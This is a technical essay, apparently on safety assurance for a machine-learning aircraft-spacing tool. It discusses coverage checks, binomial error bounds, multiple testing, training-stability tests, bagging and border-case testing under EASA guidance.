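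Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a boundary shows where data are plentiful, not where operation is safe. A dangerous condition that appears often in the records would fall inside the boundary. Their method works with continuous parameters, so a spacing tool would presumably need a separate boundary for each aircraft type, and there are few data points for rare types.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* warns against generating an operational design domain (ODD) from existing data alone, and finds EASA's guidance unclear on whether developers may do so. It is reasonable for experts to choose the parameters and for developers to use the data to find which combinations occur. To measure how well the model performs, developers still need to test it on flights that were not used to develop it.

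### Four sets of flights

De Petris and colleagues recommend at least four independent sets of data: one to train the time-to-fly models, one to train the buffer models, one to define the coverage functions and the conservative strategy, and one for the final test. Each later set lets the developers test what they built with the earlier ones on data that played no part in building it. TBS-ORD uses only three sets, because it trains both families of models on the same flights.

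Sharing training flights between the time-to-fly and buffer models matters more when each prediction is based on fewer flights. Suppose a time-to-fly model used the average of m past flights for a given type. Its typical error on a new flight would be larger than on those m flights by a factor of √((m + 1) / (m − 1)). The difference is about 1% with 90 flights, which is negligible, but 12% with nine, and a buffer model trained on those same nine flights would learn a margin that is too small by a similar proportion. A fourth data set would fix this, but the buffer models would still tend to overfit their own training data, so the independent coverage check remains necessary.

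Splitting the data further also leaves fewer examples of uncommon aircraft in each part. If the invented airport divided its 36,000 training pairs equally between the two families, the uncommon business jet from the earlier example would have 45 pairs for each family instead of 90 shared by both. On average, fewer than one of the 45 would lie beyond the 0.98 quantile. Cross-fitting is a standard way to avoid this problem. The developers train the predictor on four fifths of the flights and record its errors on the remaining fifth. They repeat this with a different fifth held out each time, until every flight has an error from a predictor that was not trained on it.

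How developers divide the flights among the sets matters as much as the number of sets. EASA requires that the test set of a safety-related application share no data points with the training and validation sets. A random split of arrival pairs would satisfy this wording but still leak information between the sets, because the follower in one pair is the leader in the next and both pairs fly through the same wind. Assigning all of a day's flights to the same set avoids most of this leakage.

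### How an average hides a failing group

The simplest use of the final test set is to divide the total number of errors by the number of pairs. Suppose one type of aircraft makes up 1% of traffic at the invented airport, and the buffer fails for it half the time. Of 12,000 test pairs, 120 involve this type and 60 of them are errors. If the other 11,880 pairs have an error rate of 1.5%, they add 178 errors. The total is 238, or 1.98%, so the tool meets its 2% target even though half the aircraft of that type arrive too early.

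De Petris and colleagues therefore require a homogeneous error rate. This also stops developers from trading one group against another, since slightly reducing the buffers of common types saves far more distance than the rare types would lose. No one can check every possible group, so homogeneity is always relative to a chosen list of groups.

The local test, the final evaluation on independent flights from the same airport, follows this principle. It runs the whole chain, including the choice between model and fallback, and compares the FTD and ITD with their design criteria. For the FTD, EASA requires developers to examine at least the subsets by leader and follower wake category, by headwind and crosswind at the surface, and by the "most represented" follower types. An aircraft type with 1% of traffic might not be among those types, so it has to be protected earlier, when the developers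 decide whether to use the model for that type at all.

### How COAST decides when to use the model

A coverage function compares the error rate within a group G with the target α:

cv(G) = 1 if P( f(X) + b(X) < Y | X in G ) < α, and 0 otherwise

The vertical bar means "given that", so the probability refers only to pairs in the group. The exact probability is unknown, so the developers estimate it from the independent coverage set. According to EASA, a group must meet two conditions. The observed error rate must be below the target, with a small tolerance, and the upper end of a confidence interval for the true rate must be below the target plus another small tolerance, epsilon. The tolerances prevent a sharp cut-off where a single error would decide whether the group passes.

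For the FTD, the developers check surface wind, runway, follower type and follower airline. They also check the old distance minimum, the runway occupancy time, the follower's wake category and the headwind in combination. Experts chose these features because they affect how aircraft fly the approach.

The strategy selector combines the answers. As De Petris and colleagues describe it, a flight is covered if both its aircraft type and its airline are covered. A pair is covered if both flights, the runway, and the combination of leader category, follower category and wind are all covered. If any answer is negative, the selector uses the conservative strategy for the pair. This strategy calculates time to fly from the expected wind along the approach and the aircraft type's average true airspeed in that headwind band. If the type is too rare for an average, the tool uses the worst-case behaviour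 of its wake category, and it can do the same for types missing from its data. The conservative buffer is a high quantile of the buffers observed for the same leader type, follower category and headwind band.

De Petris and colleagues argue that this conservative strategy preserves safety with little loss of efficiency, because uncovered pairs are "by definition rare enough". That holds for groups that fail the check for lack of data. But a common group can also fail because the model predicts it badly, and the loss could then be considerable, although the wake distance never exceeds the old minimum. A high quantile estimated from a small group is also uncertain, which weakens the safety claim. The local test needs to report errors under the conservative strategy separately, because the many covered pairs could otherwise hide them.

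Coverage can be checked without measuring errors. De Petris and colleagues describe a related tool that shortens wake separations in favourable weather. Its "support model" checks whether the training data included enough similar wind conditions, and if not, the tool keeps the full separation. This check needs fewer flights than an error count, but like the kernel boundary, it shows whether conditions are familiar rather than whether predictions are accurate.

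### How many flights a group needs

A low observed error rate in a small group proves little. If a group's true rate is p and its n pairs are independent, the chance of seeing at most k errors follows from the binomial distribution:

P(at most k errors) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of n. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true error rate were above this bound, so few errors would occur less than one time in 20.

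With no errors, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.02, 148 pairs give 0.98¹⁴⁸ = 0.0503 and 149 pairs give 0.0493, so a group with no errors needs at least 149 pairs to show an error rate below 2%. A group with one error needs 236 pairs, one with two errors needs 313, and one with five needs 523.

| Group | Pairs | Errors | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Shown to be below 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
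| Uncommon business jet | 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% | No |
| Smallest group that can pass | 149 | 0 | 0% | 1.99% | Yes |
| Medium-sized group | 500 | 5 | 1% | 2.09% | No |
| Large group | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1.69% | Yes |

The last two groups have the same observed rate and differ only in the amount of evidence. The business jet has 150 pairs in the airport's records, of which about 30 would be in the coverage set of 12,000, too few to pass however well the model predicts them. The same is true of any type with less than 1.24% of the traffic (149 ÷ 12,000), including the 1% group that failed half the time in the earlier example. A strict coverage check would have sent that type to the conservative strategy for lack of data alone.

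The test also rejects many groups whose true error rate is below 2%. A group with a true error rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of passing with 149 pairs, 44% with 500 and 79% with 1,000. A buffer model that errs 2% of the time, as designed, will fail a strict 2% test at least 95% of the time. Developers can address this by aiming the buffers at a stricter quantile, such as 0.99, which widens the spacing, or by using the tolerance. If epsilon were one percentage point, a group of 1,000 pairs with 20 errors would have an upper bound of 2.9% and would pass, but the test would then have shown only that the rate is below 3%. EASA's description of COAST gives neither the size of epsilon nor the confidence level, and a regulator would need both figures to know what "covered" means.

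The strictest of the actual wake criteria for COAST requires more data than the invented 2% limit. It allows no more than 1% of pairs to fall below the lowest of the three reference values, and showing that takes at least 299 pairs without an error. The 10% criterion takes 29 pairs and the 50% criterion five, so the rarest and most serious shortfalls are the hardest to rule out in small groups.

All these figures assume that the pairs are independent, but arrivals on the same day share the same weather. Suppose the 1,000 pairs in the large group came from five windy days, 200 per day, and errors on the same day had a correlation of just 0.01. The usual correction divides the number of pairs by 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99, leaving the equivalent of about 334 independent pairs. Dividing the ten errors by the same factor leaves about 3.3. The group no longer passes, because even with three errors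 it would need 386 pairs.

### A hundred groups at once

With a 95% bound, a group whose error rate is exactly at the limit can pass up to 5% of the time. If a developer tests 100 groups whose true error rates are all just above the 2% limit, about five will pass by luck. If the groups are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of any false pass by the number of groups. With 100 groups, each has to pass at a level of 0.05%. The overall 5% limit then holds even if the groups overlap. A group with no errors now needs 377 pairs to pass, instead of 149. The invented airport's coverage set could hold at most 31 separate groups of 377 pairs, or 80 groups of 149. Real groups overlap, because the same pair counts towards its aircraft type, its airline and its runway, but the airport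 still has too few flights to test a large number of small groups.

Most groups that pass wrongly are only slightly over the limit, which makes the worst case less serious. A group with a true error rate of 5% would have no errors in 149 pairs about once in 2,000 tries. The local test gives another chance to catch groups just over the limit. If it applied the same bound to a fresh set of the same size, a group at the limit would pass both tests at most once in 400 cases. However, EASA requires developers to show that the criteria are met "for this database", which they could read as requiring only the observed percentages.

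Repeated attempts undermine both checks. A developer who adjusts the buffers after a failed test and tries again on the same flights is starting to fit the models to those flights. Even with new flights each time, a model at the limit has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The evidence should therefore include the number of attempts, the list of groups and the date on which the developers finalized that list.

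### Checking features separately or together

COAST checks most features one at a time, which De Petris and colleagues call a strong and usually unrealistic assumption. In their example, an airline flies aircraft type A often and type B rarely, and the model predicts A very well and B very badly. The errors on B can push the airline's overall error rate over the limit. The tool then uses the conservative strategy for the airline's A flights too, although the model would have handled them safely.

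The assumption that makes the tool too cautious in that example can also make it unsafe. Suppose 3,000 pairs in the coverage set involve a certain aircraft type and 3,000 involve a certain airline. Only 60 pairs involve both, and the buffer fails in 30 of them because this airline's crews fly that type unusually fast. The other 2,940 pairs in each group contain nine errors, so the type and the airline each have 39 errors in 3,000, or 1.3%, with an upper bound of 1.7%, and both pass. The selector then uses the model for the combination, even though the buffer fails for half of those pairs.

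A coverage function for type and airline together would solve both problems, but De Petris and colleagues point out that it splits the data into smaller parts, more of which then fail for lack of flights. EASA suggests checking how thin the data become by dividing the input space into boxes and counting the points in each. Forty aircraft types, eight wind bands of 5 knots and nine temperature bands of 5 °C make 2,880 boxes. The 12,000 coverage pairs would average about four per box. Giving every box 149 pairs would take about 429,000 pairs, even if traffic were spread evenly. Because EUROCONTROL builds each airport's COAST models from that airport's own data, the models for an airport where a type is rare cannot use flights from an airport where it is common.

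One compromise is to require proof of a low error rate for single features, but to search combinations of features only for evidence of a high rate. With a true rate of 2%, five or more errors in 60 pairs would occur less than 1% of the time, so the developers could exclude any combination of that size with at least five errors. Across a thousand combinations, this would raise several false alarms. A false alarm only keeps aircraft farther apart than necessary, whereas a missed failure puts them too close together. The search would easily find the combination with 30 errors, but it would miss one with ten pairs and a single error.

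### What no method can guarantee

Ideally, the error rate would be at most 2% for every exact combination of features, with no assumptions about how aircraft behave. Statisticians call this distribution-free conditional coverage, where "coverage" means the share of cases in which the truth stays within the predicted limits and is unrelated to COAST's yes-or-no rules. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2014), in *Distribution-free Prediction Bands for Non-parametric Regression*, proved that no useful method can achieve this for continuous features, because any interval that meets this requirement at every exact value, whatever the data distribution, must be infinitely long on average. Exact values hardly ever recur in a finite sample, so without further assumptions the data can't rule out strange behaviour at any one of them. For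 a one-sided buffer, the same reasoning leads to a margin that covers whatever is physically possible.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* that it hardly helps to weaken the promise to an error rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of traffic, without naming the groups in advance. No method can do much better than the crude solution of reducing the overall error rate to α × δ. For α = 2% and δ = 1%, the overall rate would be 0.02%. Even if all the errors fell into a single group with 1% of traffic, that group's error rate would be only 2%. The invented airport would have to set its buffers at the 0.9998 quantile, and only two or three of its 12,000 coverage pairs lie beyond that.

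The theorems do not rule out guarantees for groups chosen in advance. An aircraft type, unlike an exact point on a continuous scale, can accumulate flights. Vovk's work also describes a method that calibrates each group separately. Suppose the developers hold back 49 flights of one type and record how far each one exceeded the prediction plus buffer, using a negative number if it stayed within that limit. They then add the largest of these values to the buffer. If the next flight comes from the same population, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 50, so its probability of exceeding the prediction plus the new buffer is at most 1 in 50, the 2% target.

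This method needs 49 flights where the binomial test needs 149, because its guarantee is weaker. The 2% is an average over all the sets of 49 flights that the developers might have drawn, so the rate for their own set may be higher. To be 95% confident that the buffer from their own set is large enough, they again need 149 flights. The method could still help with the business jet. With 30 flights, the largest value gives an error rate of at most 1 in 31, or 3.2%, which is more informative than only reporting "not covered".

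Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extend the idea to groups that overlap, such as types and airlines. The developers still have to name the groups beforehand, and the margins become wider or less stable with more groups or fewer flights. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) take an approach closer to COAST's in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. They train a model to predict a quantile that varies with the features, as COAST's buffer models do, and then correct its predictions with held-out data. The correction guarantees the overall rate but not the rate for each condition, though the trained model usually brings those rates closer together.

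Developers can also make some assumptions about the data. There is good physical reason to expect approach speeds to change gradually with headwind, so flights at 16 and 18 knots are informative about a flight at 17. Lei and Wasserman used a similar idea. They guaranteed the error rate within bins and showed that, if the distribution is smooth enough, the result approaches the ideal as the data grow and the bins shrink. The assumption is plausible for wind but much weaker for airlines, whose operating procedures can differ abruptly between companies, and for aircraft types, since two types in the same wake category may fly their approaches at quite different speeds.

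## Testing whether small changes in the training data change the predictions

The coverage check examines models trained on one set of flights. If the invented airport had started recording a month later, its data would differ slightly, and so would the models and the markers on the controllers' screens. Learning-algorithm stability, the subject of EASA's objective LM-11, means that such a small change in the data would hardly move the markers.

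De Petris and colleagues list this check among COAST's generic tests, which run the whole chain on artificial inputs, but they give no results. They also don't state the size of the change to the training data or the largest acceptable shift in the predictions, so anyone who wants to repeat the check has to design it.

### How to run the test

The developers first write down which changes they will make, how many times they will retrain and how large a shift they will accept. Otherwise they could pick a limit that fits the results. The limit from the earlier example, 0.1 nautical miles, is worth about 2.7 seconds at 135.7 knots. The test then has three steps:

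1. Make one change to the training data and retrain the whole chain, including the coverage functions and the conservative strategy.
2. Run the original tool and the retrained one on the same test pairs, and record the FTD and ITD from each.
3. Repeat this for every planned change, and summarise the shifts for each group of flights as well as overall.

| Change | Example at the invented airport | Weakness it can reveal |
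|---|---|---|
| Drop or replace random pairs | Leave out 3,600 of the 36,000 training pairs | Dependence on a few flights |
| Resample with replacement | Draw 36,000 pairs, of which about 22,800 are different | The same, with a larger change |
| Leave out a block | Leave out January, or one airline | Dependence on one period or operator |
| Add label noise | Alter each recorded flying time by up to a second | Sensitivity to measurement error |
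| Change the random seed | Retrain on identical data | Randomness in the training itself |

Dropping random pairs is a mild test, because other flights from the same hour, in the same wind, stay in the data. Leaving out a whole month removes those flights too, but it is a much bigger change, so it needs its own limit on how much the predictions may change. Retraining on the same data with a new random seed gives a baseline, since any shift then comes from the training procedure alone. The seed makes no difference to an ElasticNet, and it affects boosted trees only if the program draws a random sample of flights or inputs for each tree.

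The share of data removed also affects how to interpret the result. The standard error is the typical difference between a sample's average and the true average. If the developers drop a random share d of the flights, the average typically shifts by √(d / (1 − d)) standard errors, which is one standard error when they drop half the flights and a third of one when they drop a tenth. So if dropping a tenth typically moves a prediction by 0.03 miles, the original prediction is probably off by about 0.09 miles because of random sampling.

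### An average that hides a rare aircraft type

Suppose the invented airport retrains the models 20 times, each time without a random tenth of the training pairs, and compares the FTDs for all 12,000 test pairs. Most FTDs move by about 0.01 miles. One turboprop type makes up 1.3% of traffic, so the coverage set and the test set each contain 156 of its pairs. The original models make no errors on the 156 coverage pairs, and a group without errors needs only 149 pairs to pass, so the tool uses the models for this type.

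In four of the 20 retrainings, one of those coverage pairs becomes an error. A group with one error needs 236 pairs to pass, and this type has fewer, so it fails. The selector then switches the type to the conservative strategy, which adds 0.3 miles to its FTD.

| Measure over the 20 retrainings | All 12,000 test pairs | The turboprop's 156 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift (nautical miles) | 0.011 | 0.068 |
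| Largest shift (nautical miles) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of shifts above 0.1 miles | 0.26% | 20% |

An aircraft flying at 135.7 knots covers 0.3 miles in about eight seconds, a difference a controller would certainly notice. But the overall average shift is negligible, and the tool would pass a rule that 99% of all shifts must stay below 0.1 miles. The largest shift shows that there is a problem, but not how often it occurs or which aircraft it affects. It also tends to grow with the number of retrainings, so developers can make it look smaller by retraining fewer times. The share of shifts above the limit within each group is more useful, if the groups include the uncommon types.

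The change widens the turboprop's spacing, which reduces the number of landings but not safety. The safety concern is with the original tool, which uses the models for this aircraft type on evidence that one more error would overturn. The airport could treat the type as uncovered until it has more flights. Reporting every switch between the models and the conservative strategy separately would also help, because the models themselves may have changed very little.

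### Why the buffer is less stable than the prediction

The time-to-fly models estimate an average, and the buffer models estimate a high quantile, which is harder to pin down with any algorithm. If individual flights have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is s/√n for n flights. For a quantile q, it is approximately

√( q(1 − q) / n ) / g

where g is the density of flights around the quantile. Few flights lie near the 0.98 quantile, so g is small and the error large. For a bell-shaped distribution it comes to 2.9 × s/√n, and the developers need more than eight times as many flights to estimate the quantile as precisely as the average. The uncommon business jet has 90 training pairs. If its shortfalls have a standard deviation of 0.1 miles, the standard error is about 0.01 miles for their average and 0.03 for the 0.98 quantile. With a longer tail than the bell curve's,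 the difference would be larger.

Suppose the jet's four largest shortfalls are 0.52, 0.46, 0.21 and 0.19 miles, and the buffer model returns the 0.98 quantile of this type's own shortfalls. The buffer must cover at least 98% of the 90 flights, which means 89 of them, so it equals the second-largest shortfall, 0.46 miles. The developers then drop nine of the 90 flights at random and retrain the model. In 81% of cases, the flights with the two largest shortfalls both remain and the buffer stays the same. In the other 19%, at least one of them is dropped and the buffer falls by more than half, to 0.21 miles or less.

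One advantage of a quantile is that it is less sensitive to outliers than an average. If a radar fault turned the largest shortfall from 0.52 miles into 5 miles, the average would rise by 0.05 miles, but the buffer would not change.

The jet and the turboprop also show why the developers should compare the final distances rather than the separate models' outputs. The jet's buffer is unstable, but its FTD may hardly move, because the type has too few coverage pairs and the tool already uses the conservative strategy. The turboprop's models are stable, but its FTD jumps. COAST's local test also uses the final distances. The separate outputs are still worth keeping, because they help explain shifts and can reveal those that the radar minimum or the old wake minimum hides by fixing the displayed distance.

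### What stability says about new flights

Stability has a theoretical link to performance on new data. If the prediction for a flight changes a lot when that flight leaves the training set, the model has partly memorised it, and its training error will look better than its performance on new flights. Bousquet and Elisseeff turned this idea into a bound in *Stability and Generalization* (2002). Suppose that removing one training example never changes the error on any flight by more than β, and that no error exceeds M. With probability at least 1 − p, the average error on new flights is then at most the average training error plus

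2β + (4nβ + M) × √( ln(1/p) / 2n )

The bound is useful only if β shrinks quickly as n grows, since the formula multiplies it by 4n.

For some algorithms, β has a provable limit. In ridge regression and ElasticNet, the penalty λ₂Σw² gives the training objective the shape of a bowl that curves upwards in every direction. The best weights lie at the bottom. Removing one flight tilts the bowl slightly, and the steeper its sides, the less the bottom moves. If the removed flight has inputs xᵢ and the original model missed its flying time by r seconds, the prediction for any flight x changes by at most

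|r| × ‖xᵢ‖ × ‖x‖ / λ₂

where ‖x‖ is the length of the list of inputs, treated as a vector. The charge on absolute weights, λ₁Σ|w|, does not weaken this result.

At the invented airport, suppose that no predicted flying time is off by more than 20 seconds, that the inputs are scaled so that ‖x‖² never exceeds 10, and that λ₂ is 3,600. Removing one flight from the training data then changes a predicted time by at most 20 × 10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 0.056 seconds, equivalent to about 0.002 nautical miles of flight. This bound is proven and holds whichever flight the developers remove. A larger λ₂ would tighten the bound but also pull the weights towards zero and make the predictions cruder.

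Even with this proof, the developers still have to test the effect of leaving out a month of flights. If the month contains 3,000 flights, removing all of them could in theory shift a prediction 3,000 times as far as removing one, or more than 6 miles. The value of 0.056 seconds is also far too large to give a useful bound for new flights. With n = 36,000 and p = 5%, the formula gives a gap of about 52 seconds, although no error exceeds 20 seconds.

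This matters little for COAST. Kim and Barber (2022) point out in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* that developers with enough data can measure the error directly on flights kept out of training. Stability matters more when data are too scarce to hold any back, as with a rare aircraft type. The jackknife, a method for such cases, leaves out each flight in turn, predicts it from the rest, and uses the resulting errors to set an error margin. Its guarantee depends on stability because the final model is trained on one more flight than the models that produced the errors.

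Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, show that stability strengthens the coverage guarantee of the jackknife+, a refined version of the jackknife. Without further assumptions, the guarantee holds only on average over all the training sets that the developers might have drawn. If the algorithm is stable, it holds for most individual training sets, which is closer to what an airport with a single set of records needs.

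### Bagging the buffer models

The argument about the bowl does not apply to boosted trees, where one changed split can alter every later tree. Shallow trees and small steps usually make predictions more stable, but they do not provide a comparable proof of stability.

Bagging does, for any algorithm. The developers draw many random subsets of the training data, called bags, train a model on each and average the predictions. Any one flight is missing from a good share of the bags, which limits its influence. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved how far this goes. Let each bag contain a share h of the n flights, and let predictions lie between 0 and 1. With an unlimited number of bags, at most a share δ of the flights can each move a given prediction by more than ε if they are removed, provided that

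δ × ε² ≥ h / ( 4(n − 1)(1 − h) )

The result needs no assumption about the data and holds for any prediction, including one for conditions outside the training data. Suppose the invented airport limits its buffers to between 0 and 1 nautical mile and puts half the flights in each bag. For ε = 0.1 nautical miles, δ is 0.07%, so for any given arrival, at most 25 of the 36,000 training pairs can each move the buffer by more than 0.1 nautical miles.

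The theorem may not protect the business jet, whose buffer depended on only two flights. It allows 25 influential flights per prediction, and these may well be the ones that matter for a rare type. Soloff and colleagues show that bagging cannot rule this out. Their counterexample is an algorithm that memorises its training data, predicting 1 for any input in that data and 0 for any other. Removing the flight that matches the input changes the bagged prediction by h, which here is half a mile.

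In less extreme cases, bagging helps rare types too. With 45 of the jet's 90 flights in each bag, the 0.98 quantile of a bag is its largest shortfall, and the buffer is the average of these over all bags. Removing the flight with the 0.52-mile shortfall lowers this buffer by about 0.1 miles, compared with 0.25 without bagging. Bagging also lowers the initial buffer slightly, from 0.46 to about 0.43 miles, so the developers have to repeat the coverage check on the bagged model.

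Bagging requires extra computing. With 1,000 bags instead of an unlimited number, the guaranteed limit in this example rises from 0.1 to about 0.2 miles, and the share of exceptions rises by one percentage point. Soloff and colleagues note that matching the ideal guarantee takes about as many bags as there are training examples, which is usually unrealistic. For predictions without natural limits, they suggest clipping each model's output to the range seen in the training data. Liang and Barber extend the result to the removal of several flights at once. COAST's published design uses boosting without bagging, but a developer could bag the boosted models.

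### Why testing alone cannot prove stability

A regulator might prefer to test the training program as a black box. Kim and Barber examined how much such a test can prove. They call an algorithm (ε, δ)-stable if there is at most a δ probability that removing one random training example changes the prediction for a random new case by more than ε. For the invented airport, ε could be 0.1 miles and δ 5%.

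Their binomial test works as follows:

1. Divide the records into separate training sets of the full size n, with one extra flight for each as a test case.
2. On each set, train one model with all n flights and one with n − 1, using the same random seed.
3. Compare the two predictions for the test case, and count the sets in which they differ by more than ε.
4. Certify the algorithm if the count is low enough that an unstable algorithm would rarely produce it.

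The training sets must not overlap, or the results will not be independent. If none of k sets produces a large shift in the predictions, the 95% upper bound on the share of training sets that would produce one is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Ten sets give a bound of 26%, which is too high to be of much use. A bound of 5% requires 59 sets. At 36,000 pairs per set, that is more than 2.1 million pairs, 35 times as many as the airport has on record. An airport that trained on only 15,000 pairs would still need 885,000 pairs.

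It seems wasteful to use each flight only once, and a developer might hope to do better by resampling the same records thousands of times. Kim and Barber proved that this does not help in such cases. Let a be the accepted chance of certifying an unstable algorithm, u the algorithm's true unstable share, and κ the number of full-size training sets that the records could fill. For any black-box test that is valid for every algorithm and every distribution of data,

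chance of certification ≤ a × ( (1 − u) / (1 − δ) )^κ

The airport has 60,000 pairs and trains on 36,000, so κ is 1.67. With a and δ both at 5%, even a perfectly stable algorithm has at most a 5.4% chance of certification. An unstable algorithm may have a 5% chance, so the test barely distinguishes between the two.

The proof relies on hidden faults. For example, a training program might work normally unless it receives exactly 36,000 pairs and one of them has a particular flying time, specified to many decimal places. It then adds half a mile to every prediction. Removing any one pair makes the fault disappear, so the program is unstable on every training set of that size that contains the special time. If just over 5% of possible training sets contain it, there is about a 92% chance that none of the airport's 60,000 records does. If none does, the developers could not trigger the fault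 by dropping, copying and reshuffling those records, however many times they tried.

Kim and Barber show that the limit remains practically the same if the tester can read every fitted model, and even if the tester knows that all of them are linear. This is because the program that fits the models could contain the hidden fault whatever type of model it produces.

This proof applies only when flying times or inputs can take infinitely many values. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extended it to finite sets of values and limited computing time. If there are too few records, a universally valid test has to search nearly all the possible values. This is infeasible for a spacing tool even with winds in whole knots, because 40 leader types, 40 follower types and headwinds of 0 to 40 knots at five heights make about 185 billion combinations, whereas 100 full retrainings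 use 3.6 million records. Computing time is a separate limit. For algorithms that use a random seed, a test limited to ten full trainings can certify 5% instability at most 8.4% of the time, however many flights the airport has.

These theorems assume that the flights are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that their order does not affect the training. Their strictest condition is that the test must work for every conceivable program. Developers can inspect an ElasticNet program, and the bowl argument proves its stability without any test. If they bag the buffer models, they can cite Soloff and colleagues' theorem in the same way. Luo and Barber suggest studying the cases in between, such as an opaque program that prepares the inputs for a simple regression.

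Another option is to make a weaker claim. The airport has enough data to run the binomial test with training sets of 1,000 pairs, because 59 such sets, with one test case each, use 59,059 of its 60,000 records. Passing the test would show that models trained on 1,000 pairs are stable. Models trained on 36,000 pairs are probably even more stable, but that is an assumption about the algorithm.

Alternatively, the airport can limit the claim to its own records. The developers pick one training pair and one test pair at random, retrain without the training pair, and compare the test pair's FTDs before and after. If they do this 59 times and the FTD never shifts by more than 0.1 miles, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 432 million possible combinations would produce a larger shift. This result applies to the tool that controllers will use, but not to tools trained on other data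 the airport might have collected. To get the same assurance for a rare type, the developers would have to repeat the procedure with both pairs drawn from that type.

### What retraining experiments have found

The MLEAP project tried to apply LM-11 to real aviation systems. Its final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes an image model that finds damage on aircraft skin. The model's original training had taken four days, so the researchers repeated only the last stage, which adapts the model to 3,695 aircraft images in a few minutes. They removed more and more of these images and measured the model's performance on two types of dent. Performance on one type stayed at around 55%, even with more than 60% of the images removed. Performance on the other started at around 10%, varied much more, and rose markedly when about 70% of the images were removed.

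A model that improves after losing most of its data had not learned that task reliably. Removing 60% of the data is a large change, so the steady result mainly shows that the model had more images than it needed. The predictions could also have changed while the score stayed the same, because the model could find different dents each time.

The researchers could barely run this test on speech recognition for air traffic control. They estimated that training the large model once would take 2,000 days on ordinary processors, and the model did not fit in their graphics processor's memory. A smaller model trained in ten hours, but its word error rate was about 1.0, or roughly as many errors as words, compared with 0.35 for the initial model. They concluded that the objective was not applicable without suitable hardware, and that an auditor might need access to the applicant's computers or an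 expensive equivalent.

COAST has a clear advantage here because an ElasticNet or a set of boosted trees with 36,000 training pairs usually takes seconds or minutes to fit, so hundreds of retrainings are practical. MLEAP rates statistical methods as suitable for checking training stability and formal proof as unsuitable, because training algorithms are probably too large for the available tools. That may be true of neural networks, but proving training stability for an ElasticNet takes only a few lines.

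Neural networks can also vary without any change in the data. *Tuning Machine Learning Outcomes for Airfoil Aerodynamics Seed Sensitivity in Predictive Performance* describes a model trained on simulations of 91 wing sections, each under 200 conditions, to predict their aerodynamics. With the same architecture and data, performance differed by up to 250% depending on the random seed. This is the largest difference and a poor guide to the typical one, but a developer who trains such a model only once cannot know whether the seed gave good or poor performance.

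At least a difference in performance shows up in an ordinary test. Retrained models can also be equally accurate and still disagree about individual flights. If two models have the same typical error e, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their predictions typically differ by

e × √( 2(1 − ρ) )

With a typical error of 5 seconds and a correlation of 0.9, the models differ by about 2.2 seconds, or 0.08 nautical miles at 135.7 knots. Both could have a 2% error rate on the 12,000 test pairs, with 240 errors each, but have only 160 of those errors in common. Each model's other 80 errors would be arrivals that are too close with that model but safe with the other. If those 80 arrivals belong mostly to one airline, the choice of model determines whether that airline's flights meet the target. The stability test compares distances pair by pair because comparing overall error rates would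 miss these differences.

### Stable predictions that are all wrong

Retraining can only reveal errors that vary between training sets. Suppose a fault in the invented airport's radar processing records every threshold crossing eight seconds late. All 60,000 recorded flying times are then eight seconds too long, and every model trained on them overestimates flying time by eight seconds. When the developers retrain after dropping flights, leaving out months or changing seeds, the FTDs still agree to within a few hundredths of a mile.

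At 135.7 knots, each first estimate is 0.3 miles too short. The buffer models cannot make up for this because they learn from the same late time stamps, which make the predictions look correct. If the buffer is 0.2 miles and the shortfalls follow a bell curve, the true error rate is about 85%. The coverage set and the final test set contain the same fault, so both would still show an error rate of about 2%.

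Using independent flights does not protect against recording errors if the same equipment recorded every flight. COAST's generic tests compare the machine-learning distances with those from a simpler analytical model, which De Petris and colleagues calibrate on a separate data set. That comparison would expose the late time stamps only if the separate data came from a different source. A more direct check is to time a few hundred landings using another source, such as the position reports that aircraft broadcast. An eight-second error would be obvious within the first dozen landings.

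## Testing the borders: edge cases and feasible corner cases

In border tests, the developers keep the trained models fixed and move the inputs to the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), where there are often few recorded flights and the tool hands over to the conservative strategy. Retraining, by contrast, changes the training data and keeps the same test flights.

### Building the samples

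Real flights make the best border samples. The invented airport has 5,400 pairs with no headwind, so the developers don't need to construct samples for the lower end of the wind range. At the upper end, the data may not include a flight at exactly 40 knots. The developers then take a recorded pair from nearby, such as an A320 landing in 38 knots, and change the headwind to 40. This small change keeps the rest of the record believable, whereas a flight from a 12-knot day would still have the speed its crew flew in light wind.

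Some inputs depend on others. For example, COAST's buffer models use an average speed that comes from the time-to-fly models. To test a different wind, the developers should therefore change it before the time-to-fly models run and let the tool recalculate the speed. Otherwise the test flight's speed would be inconsistent with its wind.

Suppose the models use eight numerical features: headwind at five heights, crosswind, temperature and air pressure. Each has two limits, so setting one feature at a time to a limit gives 8 × 2 = 16 edge cases, and setting all eight gives 2⁸ = 256 full corners. COAST's definition of corner cases also includes samples with "most" features at a limit. There are C(8, k) × 2ᵏ ways to set exactly k features to their limits. If "most" means at least five, summing over k from 5 to 8 gives 4,864 samples, including the full corners. These counts are for one aircraft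 type; with 40 follower types, there are 10,240 full corners alone.

Software can also search for difficult border samples. In *MLEAP*, the summary of that project's final report, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues mention black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box methods, which also use its internal structure. White-box search suits boosted trees because the stored model lists every split.

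### Removing impossible corners

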